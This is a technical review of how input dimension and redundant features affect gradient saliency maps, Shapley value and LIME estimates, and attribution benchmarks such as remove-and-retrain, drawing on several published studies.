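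Adding pixels can make gradients larger even when it adds no information. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the reason with one neuron connected to d inputs. Networks usually start with weights of variance 1/d, so that the output doesn't grow with the number of inputs. The average absolute weight is then about 0.8/√d, so the d absolute weights sum to about 0.8·√d. Going from 3,072 to 196,608 inputs raises this sum from about 44 to 354, although the Euclidean length of the gradient stays near 1.

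They prove that the same scaling holds at the start of training for a wide class of deep networks. To see whether it survives training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size. At the largest size every original pixel has 64 exact copies. Test accuracy was the same at all sizes, but the sum of absolute slopes still grew in proportion to √d. (These are slopes of the loss, the error measure that training minimises.)

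Redundancy alone doesn't require this growth. If a network divided a pixel's slope equally among its 64 copies, each would get 1/64 of it and the sum of absolute slopes would stay the same. Leftover initial weights would produce growth with √d, though the experiment didn't test that explanation directly. As a further sign of it, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that during training, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on test images. They think this may mean that networks revert to their initial behaviour away from the training examples.

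A newer study measured how easily an attacker could change a network's prediction at different image sizes, but did not measure the gradients themselves. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures, all shrunk to between 64 and 400 pixels per side. For each network, they found the smallest mean squared change per pixel that fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The change needed was generally smaller for larger images.

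The result depends on measuring the change per pixel. For one model on the seed images, the required change per pixel fell from 1.74 to 0.173 millionths, about a tenth of its original value. But the largest images have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest, so the total squared change rose almost fourfold. The model also resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels first, so the network always received the same number of values. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

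### Changing how the network trains

The noise comes from the initial weights, so the most direct remedy is to make them smaller. In the two-layer network, halving them halves the gradient along the unused directions, and training can still build up the weights along the data. Melamed and colleagues show that smaller initial weights make the network more robust to changes off the data subspace. This remedy is harder to apply in deep networks, where Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that small initial weights weaken the signal at every layer until the network can't learn.

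An L2 penalty (the penalty on squared weights used in ridge regression) also works in the two-layer setting. Each step multiplies the unused weights by a number slightly below 1, and the data contribute no gradient to offset the shrinkage. If that number is 0.9999, 37% of the initial weight remains after 10,000 steps and 0.7% after 50,000. A weak penalty or a short training run therefore leaves much of the noise.

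Another approach is adversarial training, which searches for the small change to each training example that increases the loss most, then trains the network on the changed example. These changes don't have to preserve the redundancy in the data, so the network gets examples that differ along directions in which the original data never vary.

The result depends on how the procedure limits the changes. One option is to let every feature change by at most ε. In a linear model, the worst such change moves the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Another is to limit the total length of the change to ε, in which case the output moves by ε times the length of the weight vector. The effects on the thermometer models are:

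| Weights | Fraction of gradient in data subspace | Worst change, limit per feature | Worst change, limit on total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.71 | ε | ε |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | ε | 0.71·ε |
| (3, −2) | 0.20 | 5·ε | 3.61·ε |

Limiting the total length favours equal weights, which remove the unused part. Limiting each feature separately discourages weights of opposite sign but, like the lasso, treats (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) equally. A map can therefore be sparse, with most scores near zero, without being aligned with the data, or aligned without being sparse.

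Bordt and colleagues used the limit on total length, which raised the gradient's average fraction in the tangent space from 0.31 to 0.68 on the small digits and improved alignment in every other task. In ordinary training, the fraction began at the level of random noise, rose quickly, and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented this decline.

The limit on each feature is more common in practice, and several researchers have noticed that it produces sparse saliency maps. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offer a mathematical explanation for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. Their version of adversarial training adds to the usual loss an L2 penalty and a term proportional to how far a change of size ε can push the output in the wrong direction.

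According to the theorem, at least a subsequence of the trained networks approaches a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss as the numbers of examples and neurons grow and ε and the penalty shrink towards zero at comparable rates. If several classifiers share that loss, the limit is one that minimises the average sum of absolute slopes plus a measure of complexity. Penalties on sums of absolute values tend to push many of them to zero, as in the lasso, which would explain the sparse maps.

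The theorem assumes that the data can fall anywhere in the input region, so it doesn't cover unused directions. Its training objective matches standard adversarial training exactly only for particular loss functions. The theorem also doesn't fully match the paper's experiments, which used the cross-entropy loss. This loss is strictly convex in the output, so if the data can fall anywhere, at most one classifier has the lowest expected loss, and the slope penalty can't affect which one is selected. The penalty can still matter with finite data, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

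Lunk and colleagues measured sparsity with the Hoyer index,

(√d − sum of absolute slopes / length of gradient) / (√d − 1),

which is 0 if all slopes have the same size and 1 if only one is non-zero. They trained networks with 4,096 hidden neurons to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10:

| Training | Hoyer index |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with or without an L2 penalty | about 0.12 |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.20 |
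| The version in the theorem | 0.22 |

Larger networks showed the same trend toward sparsity on CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet photograph collection. As the theory predicts, adversarial training with a limit on total length didn't increase sparsity. But the sparsity values are low on a scale from 0 to 1, where a list of 3,072 independent normal random numbers would score about 0.21. Lunk and colleagues note that very few slopes in the ImageNet networks are exactly zero and that most are very small.

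*SaliencyDecor* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues, 2026) argues that correlation between a network's internal features makes maps noisy. During training, its method transforms these features so that they are uncorrelated within groups of 64. It also masks the 25% of input features with the smallest gradients and penalises the network if its prediction changes.

Decorrelating hidden features can't remove the noise in Melamed and colleagues' theorem. Adding a multiple of x1 − x2 to a hidden neuron's input doesn't change the neuron's value on any real data, so it doesn't change the correlations between neurons. Masking could help, because it can change one copy of an input without the other. The SaliencyDecor paper reports only accuracy when it compares the method's components, so the comparison doesn't show which of them sharpens the maps. On CIFAR-10, an existing method that only decorrelates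 hidden features reached 81.4% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training and 95.1% for SaliencyDecor.

The maps look sharper, and accuracy was at least as high as with ordinary training on all the data sets. Karkehabadi and colleagues also removed pixels from handwritten digits in order of their scores and measured how fast accuracy fell. The area under the accuracy curve was 3,707 for SaliencyDecor and 5,353 for ordinary training, and they interpret the smaller area as evidence that SaliencyDecor's map identifies the important pixels better. But the two curves come from different networks, so accuracy may have fallen faster because the network trained with SaliencyDecor tolerates missing pixels less well, even if its map is no more faithful.

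Every remedy that retrains the network has the same problem. The clean gradient describes the new network. If the old network is still in use, its own noisy gradient describes it more faithfully.

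## How the number of inputs adds error to attribution scores

Software can compute gradients exactly, so the noise in a saliency map comes from the trained network. But analysts usually have to estimate Shapley values and LIME scores, and the estimates get worse as the number of features, d, grows. This is an example of the curse of dimensionality, a term for problems that arise because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with d.

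A large number of inputs adds error to attribution scores in four ways. There are too many sets of features to evaluate, too few rows to estimate conditional distributions, too few artificial examples close to the input, and so many scores that noise can outrank a real signal. All four problems occur even when the features are independent. Redundancy makes them worse by splitting credit among copies and making artificial inputs unrealistic, but it can also make the estimation problem smaller than the number of features suggests.

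### Too many coalitions

A coalition is a set of features whose values are known. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions, 30 have about a billion, and 100 have about 1.3 × 10^30. An exact Shapley value depends on the value function v of every coalition. Some models, such as linear models and decision trees, have shortcuts for computing it, but for others the software evaluates only a sample of coalitions.

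Permutation sampling averages each feature's contribution over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. Kernel SHAP instead uses a regression:

1. Draw coalitions at random, favouring very small and very large ones.
2. Compute v for each coalition.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts v from which features are in the coalition, and force its coefficients to add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.
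4. Use the coefficients as the attribution scores.

In a regression on all the coalitions, each one with s features gets the weight

(d − 1) / (C(d, s)·s·(d − s)),

where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. Sarpong and Commey note that the coefficients are then exactly the Shapley values. With a sample, Kernel SHAP draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to these weights.

The SHAP library's documentation has long given a default budget of 2d + 2,048 coalitions for d features. This covers every coalition for up to 11 features, but for 100 features it covers only 2,248 of the 1.3 × 10^30 coalitions.

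That tiny fraction can still be enough for accurate scores, because the error depends on how much a feature's contribution varies from one order to another. If the contributions have standard deviation t, averaging over P orders gives a standard error of t/√P. Each order takes about d evaluations, so m evaluations give a standard error of about t·√(d/m). For a given t, the number of evaluations needed to keep the error constant therefore grows in proportion to d, not 2^d. With 100 features, 2,248 evaluations cover 22 orders and give a standard error of 0.21·t. For a linear model with the marginal value function, t is zero and a single order gives the exact scores.

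Copies of an input can increase this sampling error under the conditional value function. When ten exact copies share a credit of 3, the first copy in each order gets all of it. Each copy's Shapley value is therefore 0.3, but t, the standard deviation of its credit across orders, is 0.9. After 22 orders, the standard error is 0.19, almost two-thirds of the Shapley value. Each copy also has about a 10% chance of never coming first in those orders, which would make its estimated score zero.

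*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) modifies Kernel SHAP to sample all coalition sizes equally often. For d inputs and a fixed probability of failure, the modified method, Leverage SHAP, needs on the order of d·log d + d/ε evaluations of v to keep the relative squared error below ε·γ. Here γ measures how far v is from a sum of separate contributions from each input.

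*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that the error follows its simpler large-sample formula once the number of evaluations is of order d·(log d)⁴ for Kernel SHAP or d·(log d)² for Leverage SHAP. Both results leave out the constants, so an analyst can't use them to choose the number of evaluations, but they confirm that this number need not grow exponentially with d.

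Musco and Witter tested the methods with ten evaluations per feature on tree models, whose exact Shapley values are quick to compute. The table gives the median squared error relative to the sum of the squared scores, so 0.01 corresponds to an error of about 10%.

| Data set | Kernel SHAP | Optimised Kernel SHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.0177 | 0.0021 | 0.0001 |
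| Artificial, independent features | 0.0207 | 0.0046 | 0.0023 |
| Artificial, correlated features | 0.0405 | 0.0085 | 0.0048 |
| NHANES health survey | 0.0380 | 0.0041 | 0.0023 |
| Communities | 0.0876 | 0.0161 | 0.0092 |

The housing data have only eight features, so 80 evaluations cover almost a third of the coalitions. The optimised version of Kernel SHAP avoids repeats and evaluates each coalition together with its complement, the features it leaves out. This pairing alone reduced the error of Leverage SHAP by a factor of about four or more.

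Adding features increases the error in attribution scores more when the number of coalitions (subsets of features) evaluated stays fixed. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) uses Shapley values to measure how much each variable confounds an estimate of a causal effect. With 1,024 coalitions, the choice of estimator mattered more as the number of variables increased. The results improved with more coalitions but were still worse than in problems with fewer variables.

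### Too few rows for conditional averages

An analyst who could evaluate every coalition would still have to estimate the conditional value function from data. Twenty yes-or-no features have 1,048,576 possible combinations, so a dataset of 10,000 rows contains fewer than 1% of them.

The simplest way to estimate v is to average the predictions for rows that match the known features exactly. If the features are independent fair coin flips, about 313 of the 10,000 rows match on five features and about 10 match on ten. With 15 known features, usually only the row being explained matches. The average is then the prediction for that row, so the features appear informative only because together they identify the row.

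Suppose the model is f = x1, and each coin is recorded as 1 or −1. Knowing only other coins should leave the expected output at zero. But when s other coins are known, exact matching gives on average

x1·(1 − e^(−q))/q, where q = 10,000/2^s.

This is almost zero for small s and almost x1 for large s. Averaged over all coalitions, x1 gets only 66% of the credit when there are 20 features, and the 19 irrelevant features share the rest. With 100 features, x1 gets 13%.

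Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, call this error observation bias because it comes from having too few rows. Structural bias, by contrast, comes from a wrong assumption about the data, and adding rows does not remove it. In their example of observation bias, a model uses only x2, and one row in a sample of 100 has an unusually high value of x1. No other row matches that value, so x1 gets half the credit for the prediction.

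Reducing one bias often increases the other. Aas and colleagues smoothed the estimate by also using rows close to the known values. This worked well for coalitions of up to about three features, but assuming a normal distribution worked better for larger ones. In the ten-feature simulation, combining the two methods this way gave their lowest average error, 0.199, compared with 0.307 for smoothing alone and 0.377 for the normal distribution alone. They could not compute the correct values in higher dimensions, so they did not test accuracy there.

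Another approach is to train a neural network to predict the model's output from any subset of the features. Zhao and colleagues tested this on datasets of bicycle rentals and census incomes, each with fewer than 20 features. The observation bias of marginal scores levelled off at about 1,000 rows. With 10,000 rows of census data, the neural network's bias was still much higher than the other methods' bias.

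They also added a pure noise feature that was near 0 in most rows but near 10 in about one row in 1,000. Even with the full training data, the network gave it high importance in rows where it was near 10. The census training set had 32,561 rows, so only about 33 would have had such a value.

Exact copies of an input provide another check, because their true conditional scores are equal. In census data with both weekly hours and weekly minutes worked, marginal scoring assigned all the credit to hours, while the neural network split it unequally between the two. Zhao and colleagues count both results as errors because they want to estimate conditional scores.

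Better methods for handling coalitions of features don't remove the error that comes from limited data. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) computes Shapley values for models that multiply separate functions of each feature, and its target error is below one millionth even for 1,000 features. But in one test it fills in missing features from only eight training rows, and its guarantee does not cover the error from using so few.

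### LIME's neighbours are far away

LIME doesn't need conditional distributions, because it creates its own data around the input. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyse the default version for tables of continuous features:

1. Divide the values of each feature into four bins, each with a quarter of the data.
2. Create 5,000 artificial rows. For each feature separately, choose a bin at random and draw a value from it.
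3. Record a 1 for each feature that falls in the same bin as in the input being explained, and a 0 otherwise.
4. Give each row the weight e^(−k/(2h²)), where k is the number of zeros. The paper gives the default bandwidth h as √(0.75·d).
5. Fit a linear model, with a small ridge penalty, that predicts the original model's output from the ones and zeros. Its coefficients are the attribution scores.

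The second step breaks the match between copies of a feature. Two thermometers that always agree share a bin in every real row, but fall in different bins in 75% of the artificial rows. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for a linear model, each score is the feature's weight times a number that depends only on the bins. The thermometer model (3, −2) therefore gives scores in the ratio 3 to −2, and a feature that the model doesn't use gets zero, apart from sampling noise. LIME resembles marginal Shapley values in both respects.

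Zhao and colleagues measured how often a similar procedure creates unrealistic rows. They kept some features of a real row and drew each of the others independently. A classifier trained to detect artificial rows flagged 76% of these rows in the bicycle data and 69% in the census data. When they instead took all the other features from a single real row, as in marginal Shapley values, the classifier flagged 54% and 45%.

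LIME weights artificial rows by their distance from the input to make its explanation local, but when there are many features, near and far rows get almost the same weight. An artificial row typically differs from the input in three-quarters of the features, so its weight is about e^(−0.5) = 0.61 however many features there are. With 100 features, almost all the weights are between 0.55 and 0.67, and even the closest of the 5,000 rows differs from the input in about 60 features.

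This hardly matters for a linear model, because the bandwidth doesn't affect the size of its scores. For interactions, it matters a lot. Suppose the model is x1·x2, both features are distributed symmetrically around 0, and each equals the average of its top bin. All the other features are irrelevant. Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for models of this kind gives:

| Total features | Weighted share of rows in x1's bin | Score of x1 as share of prediction |
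|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.8% | 12% |
| 10 | 26.3% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 25.1% | 0.2% |

Marginal Shapley values would give x1 half of the prediction in every case. LIME's score shrinks because it approaches the global average change in output when x1 is in its top bin and the other features can take any value. This average is zero for x1·x2, so adding irrelevant features can hide a real interaction even when no features are redundant.

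A smaller bandwidth makes the explanation more local but gives most of the sample very little weight. With h = 1 and 100 features, the weights are so uneven that the 5,000 rows carry only about as much information as 17 equally weighted ones, far too few to estimate 100 coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, had already warned that the bandwidth is hard to choose. In the later paper, changing the bandwidth reversed the sign of one feature's score in a model trained on wine data. They recommend large bandwidths and consider the default satisfactory, but the table shows that the more stable explanations these produce can miss interactions.

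Their theorem on sampling error gives a bound too loose to help an analyst choose a sample size. At the default bandwidth, the number of rows it requires grows at least as fast as the seventh power of the number of features, and exceeds 10^16 for ten features. In their simulations with linear models, 5,000 rows were enough to give scores close to the theoretical values for both 10 and 20 features.

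### Noise among many small scores

Estimation error can change how inputs are ranked even when every error is modest. Shapley values have to add up to a fixed total, so their average shrinks in proportion to 1/d as the number of inputs, d, increases. Meanwhile, the largest estimation error tends to grow.

Suppose each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The probability that a particular error exceeds a is at most e^(−a²/(2s²)), so the expected number of errors above a is at most d times that. This limit equals 1 when

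a = s·√(2·ln d),

which is also an upper limit on the average size of the largest error. It is 2.1·s for 10 features, 3.5·s for 500 and 4.3·s for 10,000.

If one of 500 features has a true score of 6·s and the others have true scores of zero, it will almost certainly rank first despite the noise. But if six copies share that score equally, each has a true score of only s, and the noise will place, on average, 118 of the 494 irrelevant features above any given copy.

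More sampling reduces the noise, but the attribution is still split among the copies. For each copy to stand out as clearly as the single feature did, s would have to fall to a sixth of its value. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so this takes 36 times as many samples, or k² times as many for k copies.

Scores can also be small because many features really contribute. One of *QuadraSHAP*'s tests keeps 30% of the features informative but weakens each one's effect as d grows. If 300 independent features of variance 1 contribute equally to a target of variance 1, each has a weight of 0.058.

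Noise also distorts summaries based on absolute scores, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel. In the example with a single real feature, the other 499 features have an average absolute score of 0.8·s. Their absolute scores add up to about 398·s, so the real feature's share of the total is 1.5%. *ConfoundingSHAP* evaluates estimators by the share of the total absolute score that goes to the true confounders, so this effect may partly explain its worse results in larger problems.

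### When redundancy makes estimation easier

When many columns overlap, conditional Shapley values are easier to estimate than the number of columns suggests. If 60 features form 20 groups of three exact copies, they have about 10^18 coalitions. But knowing one copy is equivalent to knowing all three, so v takes at most 2^20, or 1,048,576, different values.

The analyst also needs fewer rows. Twenty yes-or-no features in four groups of five identical copies have only 16 possible combinations, so 10,000 rows would provide 625 examples of each if they were equally common. Zhao and colleagues point out that, when features are dependent, drawing each one independently may require more data than estimating the conditional distribution, because independent draws create combinations that never occur.

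An estimator benefits only if it uses this structure. In the example of ten copies with a total credit of 3, permutation sampling gave each score a standard error of 0.19. The copies' scores add up to exactly 3 in every order, so averaging them removes the error completely. But the analyst has to know which features are copies. Averaging also doesn't work for marginal scores, which can differ between copies.

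The closest experimental evidence concerns causal Shapley values. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) uses a causal graph to identify coalitions that must have the same value. At a small budget, this reduced the median relative error of one regression-based estimator from 0.0079 to 0.00038, but the median error of Leverage SHAP rose from 0.0082 to 0.0098. Identifying the equivalent coalitions also took extra time.

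Other recent estimators use structure in the model instead of redundancy in the data. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interactions between features to Kernel SHAP's regression. This improves accuracy, but the budget of model evaluations has to be at least as large as the number of terms, and including every pair of 79 features takes 3,160 terms. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) reduces the number of terms by first detecting which interactions matter. On problems with many features, it clearly outperformed other methods that work with any budget when it had enough evaluations to find the interactions. With smaller budgets, it did about as well as those methods.

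None of these experiments varied only the redundancy of the data. Musco and Witter's results suggest that ordinary estimators don't automatically benefit from redundancy. Their two artificial data sets both have 60 features, but the errors were about twice as large when the features were correlated. The value function in that test ignored the correlation, so the correlation could affect the errors only indirectly, for example by changing what the trees learned.

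## What tests with known answers show

Researchers can check an estimated Shapley value against the exact one, but to check whether a score is the right one, they need a correct answer to compare it with. When inputs are redundant, there may be several. Suppose a benchmark generates its target from the first of two thermometers, y = x1, and training produces a model with weights (0.5, 0.5). On the 21-degree day, the marginal Shapley values are 3 and 3. Whether they are right depends on the target of the test:

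| Target of the test | Expected answer | Verdict on 3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The function that generated the data | 6, 0 | Wrong |
| The trained model | 3, 3 | Right |
| The total for both thermometers | 6 | Right |
| The rise in error after removing one thermometer and retraining | 0, 0 | Wrong |

### Networks trained on a known function

*Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) introduced a benchmark in which a known function generates the target. The function adds up a separate contribution from each input, and that contribution is the input's correct attribution score. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) used this design to study correlated inputs in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*. Their inputs are artificial maps of sea-surface temperature with 460 ocean cells. Each cell has its own piecewise-linear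 function, and the target is the sum of these functions' outputs, with no noise.

They started with the correlations in real temperature records and strengthened them in nine steps:

new correlation = (1 − w)·previous correlation + w

The weight w rises from 0.1 to 0.9. If each step builds on the last, two originally unrelated cells have a correlation of 0.10 after the first step, 0.94 after the sixth and 0.9996 after the ninth. For each step and each of four sample sizes, from 1,000 to 1 million, Krell and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed. They measured how closely each network's attribution map matched the true scores and the other networks' maps.

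Stronger correlation did not lower the average agreement with the true scores for either Input × Gradient or Kernel SHAP. With 1,000 examples, it raised the average at first, perhaps because smoother maps made the prediction task easier. But the agreement varied much more between maps, especially from the sixth step onwards. With a million examples, the maps matched the true scores closely at every level of correlation.

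The noise-free target probably contributed to that last result, because it lets a network learn from even tiny differences between cells. In a linear model with noise, estimating the difference between two weights equally precisely takes 100 times as many rows when the features have a correlation of 0.99 as when they are independent.

Krell and colleagues conclude that the variation came mostly from the networks rather than the explanation methods. In one check, they set 50 random cells to zero and compared the change in the prediction with the sum of those cells' scores. The agreement between the two hardly changed as correlation grew. This is good evidence that the maps described the networks. However, the check treats missing cells much as the attribution methods do, so it can't test whether that treatment is sound.

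When the networks' maps agreed with one another, the maps also tended to match the true scores. Krell and colleagues therefore suggest using disagreement between retrained networks as a warning sign when the true scores are unknown. Agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are right, because all the networks can share the same error. If every training run gives the two thermometers equal weights, all the models produce scores of 3 and 3, even if the target came from the first thermometer alone.

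Grouping cells into square patches improved the match with the true scores. Most of the gain came from replacing single cells with two-by-two patches, which suggests that the networks mainly moved credit between close neighbours. Applying SHAP to whole patches gave almost the same results as adding up the scores of their cells. Krell and colleagues take this as further evidence that correlation did not distort SHAP. However, the target was additive, and for an additive model the two calculations agree at any correlation under the marginal value function.

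When features interact, adding their scores can give a different result from scoring them as one feature. For the model x1·x2·x3, with every input at 1 and a baseline of 0, each feature scores 1/3. The first two features score 2/3 if we add their scores, but 1/2 if we treat them as one feature. *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* reports that explanations of FogNet, a convolutional network that predicts coastal fog, depended heavily on how the analyst grouped the cells, and that relying on a single grouping was misleading.

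### Adding redundant columns to a table

Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, chose a different target, which was the SHAP values of a baseline model trained without redundant features. They generated two features between −1 and 1 and labelled each row according to the value of

cos(x1²·π/180) − sin(x2·π/180) + x1·x2.

In this range the cosine is almost exactly 1 and the sine stays between -0.02 and 0.02, so the label depends almost entirely on x1·x2.

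The first change made x1 and x2 correlated but kept the labelling rule the same. The SHAP values fell, but returned to roughly their earlier level when the explainer used uncorrelated background data. The marginal Shapley values for x1·x2 explain this. If both features have mean 0 and covariance c, the average output is c and each feature scores (x1·x2 − c)/2. A positive correlation raises the average output, which lowers both scores by c/2 even if the model stays the same.

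In the next experiment, Barr and colleagues added two redundant features, each a random linear combination of x1 and x2, and two columns of noise. They trained a new network on this data, and the parts of its explanation did not sum to the baseline values. They show this only in contour plots, so the size of the discrepancy is unclear.

The mismatch can occur even when SHAP satisfies efficiency. Suppose one model computes x1 + x2 and another reads the same sum from a redundant column, x3. If x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and all the averages are zero, SHAP gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0 in the first model, and gives x3 a score of 1 in the second. The totals match, but the second explanation doesn't show how much of x3's credit belongs to x1. The totals can also differ if the networks predict different probabilities, even when both classify every row correctly.

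### A test of consistency

Sengupta and colleagues don't choose a correct score at all. Their Explanation Reliability Index, ERI, measures whether an explanation stays the same when the input, the model or the data change slightly:

ERI = 1/(1 + D)

Here D is the average difference between the explanations before and after the change. In the redundancy test, one feature gradually becomes a copy of another. The test removes the copy's score from the original explanation and compares the result with the explanation obtained after merging the two features. The two explanations should become identical as α approaches 1.

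Discarding a score affects the result. On the 21-degree day, an efficient method gives a single merged thermometer the full score of 6. The model (0.5, 0.5) gives 3 and 3, and discarding one of them leaves 3. If D is the absolute difference between the merged score and the remaining one, D is 3 and ERI is 0.25. Adding the two scores instead would give 6 and a perfect ERI of 1. The test therefore penalises methods that divide credit between copies, but not a measure such as mutual information, which gives each copy full credit.

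This may partly explain why Sengupta and colleagues found dependence-based measures more reliable than SHAP and gradient methods. Their benchmark included brain recordings, electricity demand and CIFAR-10 images. With an absolute difference, the index also depends on units, so the ERI of 0.25 would be 0.16 if the model predicted in Fahrenheit. A method that gave every input the same fixed scores would score a perfect 1. Sengupta and colleagues accept that the index measures stability and can't replace a test of whether an explanation is faithful.

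### Can users detect redundancy from the scores?

Tests can also measure whether an explanation helps someone find a known fault in the data. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a census data set, a trained model and an explanation tool. Five used SHAP, and six used the plots from a generalised additive model (GAM). Two of the features, "Education" and "EducationNum", held the same information. The researchers asked how each related to income, and three participants noticed the redundancy.

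With so few participants, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 6% to 61%. The study had no comparison group without a tool, and the names of the two columns were a clue. Its evidence about misuse is stronger. Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists and found that many trusted the tools too much and few could accurately describe what the plots showed.

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) replaced the user with a neural network, which they call an agent. They created many versions of the census data. About half had a redundant pair of features, and in the others they randomised one feature of the pair. For each version, the agent received 1,000 rows with the model's predictions and attribution scores, and had to classify the pair as redundant or not. They varied the degree of redundancy by changing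 the share of rows in which the two features carried the same information.

| Share of rows with the defect | SHAP | GAM | LIME | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.7% | 56.5% | 56.7% | 57.6% |
| 30% | 78.3% | 58.9% | 57.3% | 56.6% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 84.0% | 54.5% | 53.7% |
| 70% | 96.8% | 69.8% | 54.8% | 55.2% |
| 90% | 99.7% | 71.9% | 55.3% | 58.8% |

The GAM figures are averages over three runs, which differed widely when the defect affected 50% or more of the rows. At 90%, the average and spread are what we would expect if the agent almost solved the task in one run and barely beat chance in the other two.

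Marginal scores can reveal that two features are redundant copies, but only if the model uses both. In the thermometer model (0.5, 0.5), the two scores are equal every day, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line, which suggests that the features overlap. In the model (1, 0), the second score is always zero, as it would be for an irrelevant feature, so the scores don't reveal the overlap.

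The agent may have just checked whether both features had substantial scores. This could work well in the test because a randomised feature contains no useful information, so its scores should be close to zero, whereas a redundant feature's scores can be larger. But the same rule would also flag two independent, informative features as redundant.

Attribution scores are also an indirect way to find redundancy. The agents received the rows, so they could in principle have compared the two columns directly. If 10% of the rows match and the rest are random, the correlation is about 0.1, with a standard error of about 0.03 for 1,000 rows. A cutoff halfway between 0 and 0.1 would give the right answer about 94% of the time, compared with 74.7% for the agent with SHAP.

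Chen, Johnson and colleagues tested people on another defect, in which average values replaced some of the ages, but not on whether they could find the redundant features. With SHAP, the agent reached 100% accuracy on the age defect, while human participants averaged only 67%. An agent's success shows that the scores contain a usable signal, but most users may not notice it.

### Deleting the most important pixels

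A deletion test removes the inputs with the highest scores and measures how much accuracy falls. If the model stays the same, the fall may be due to the strangeness of the altered images and not to the loss of information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to solve this with remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
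2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat this for larger shares, training five networks each time.

When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5% without retraining. After retraining on the altered images, accuracy was 63.53%. Most of the fall came from testing the network on a kind of image it had not been trained on, and the remaining 10% of the pixels still contained most of the useful information. Hooker and colleagues suggest that correlation between pixels may explain this redundancy.

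ROAR measures how much accuracy a new model loses when it is trained without the pixels an attribution method ranks highest. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random removal. SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient map, but two of its variants did much better than random. One squares the gradients from noisy copies of the image before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

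ROAR can favour the wrong ranking when signals have copies. Suppose the target is 2·A + B, where A and B are independent and have variance 1, and the data contain five copies of A. The signal A accounts for 4 of the 5 units of variance. Shapley values of the reduction in squared error give each copy 0.8 and B a score of 1, so B ranks first. The table gives the squared error after retraining:

| Features removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
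|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of A first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| B first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

ROAR gives a better score to the ranking whose removals lower accuracy more. Ranking B first lowers accuracy more at four of the six levels and on average, although B is the weaker signal. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy is gone, and they recommend looking for a sudden drop. Here the drop appears at the fifth removal, but a test at only a few levels could miss where it begins.

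Their test on artificial data also shows why retraining changes what is measured. Four of the 16 features contain the signal, and all 16 share a disturbance. When the other 12 were removed first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, but retrained models lost no accuracy. The 12 features are suppressors that the original model can use to cancel the disturbance, so at least part of the drop reflects a real dependence on them, although the paper treats it as an error caused by not retraining. A retrained model can cancel the disturbance using the four features that remain.

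*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) also warns that a model reduced to inputs chosen by their attribution scores may predict well without reflecting the correct physical mechanisms, particularly when the kept and discarded inputs are correlated.

### The shape of the removed area

Later experiments supported part of the ROAR result but changed its interpretation. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing up to 70% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images did not reduce accuracy when the pixels were selected using Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation or a version of SHAP. Methods with smooth maps did better, and smoothing the map from the paper's own method brought its result close to those of the best methods.

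Redundancy between neighbouring pixels may let a blurred attribution map do better on ROAR without being any better at finding important pixels. Suppose an image consists of two-by-two blocks of identical pixels. Removing two pixels from every block loses no information, but removing half of the blocks, which deletes the same number of pixels, loses everything they contained. With a blurred map, ROAR tends to remove whole areas, so it deletes more information.

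*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) tested this kind of processing. Blurring a map, or replacing each score with the highest one nearby, often improved the ROAR result, even though neither can add information about the model. The processed map might present the same information in a more useful order, but a better ROAR result doesn't necessarily mean that a map reveals more about the model.

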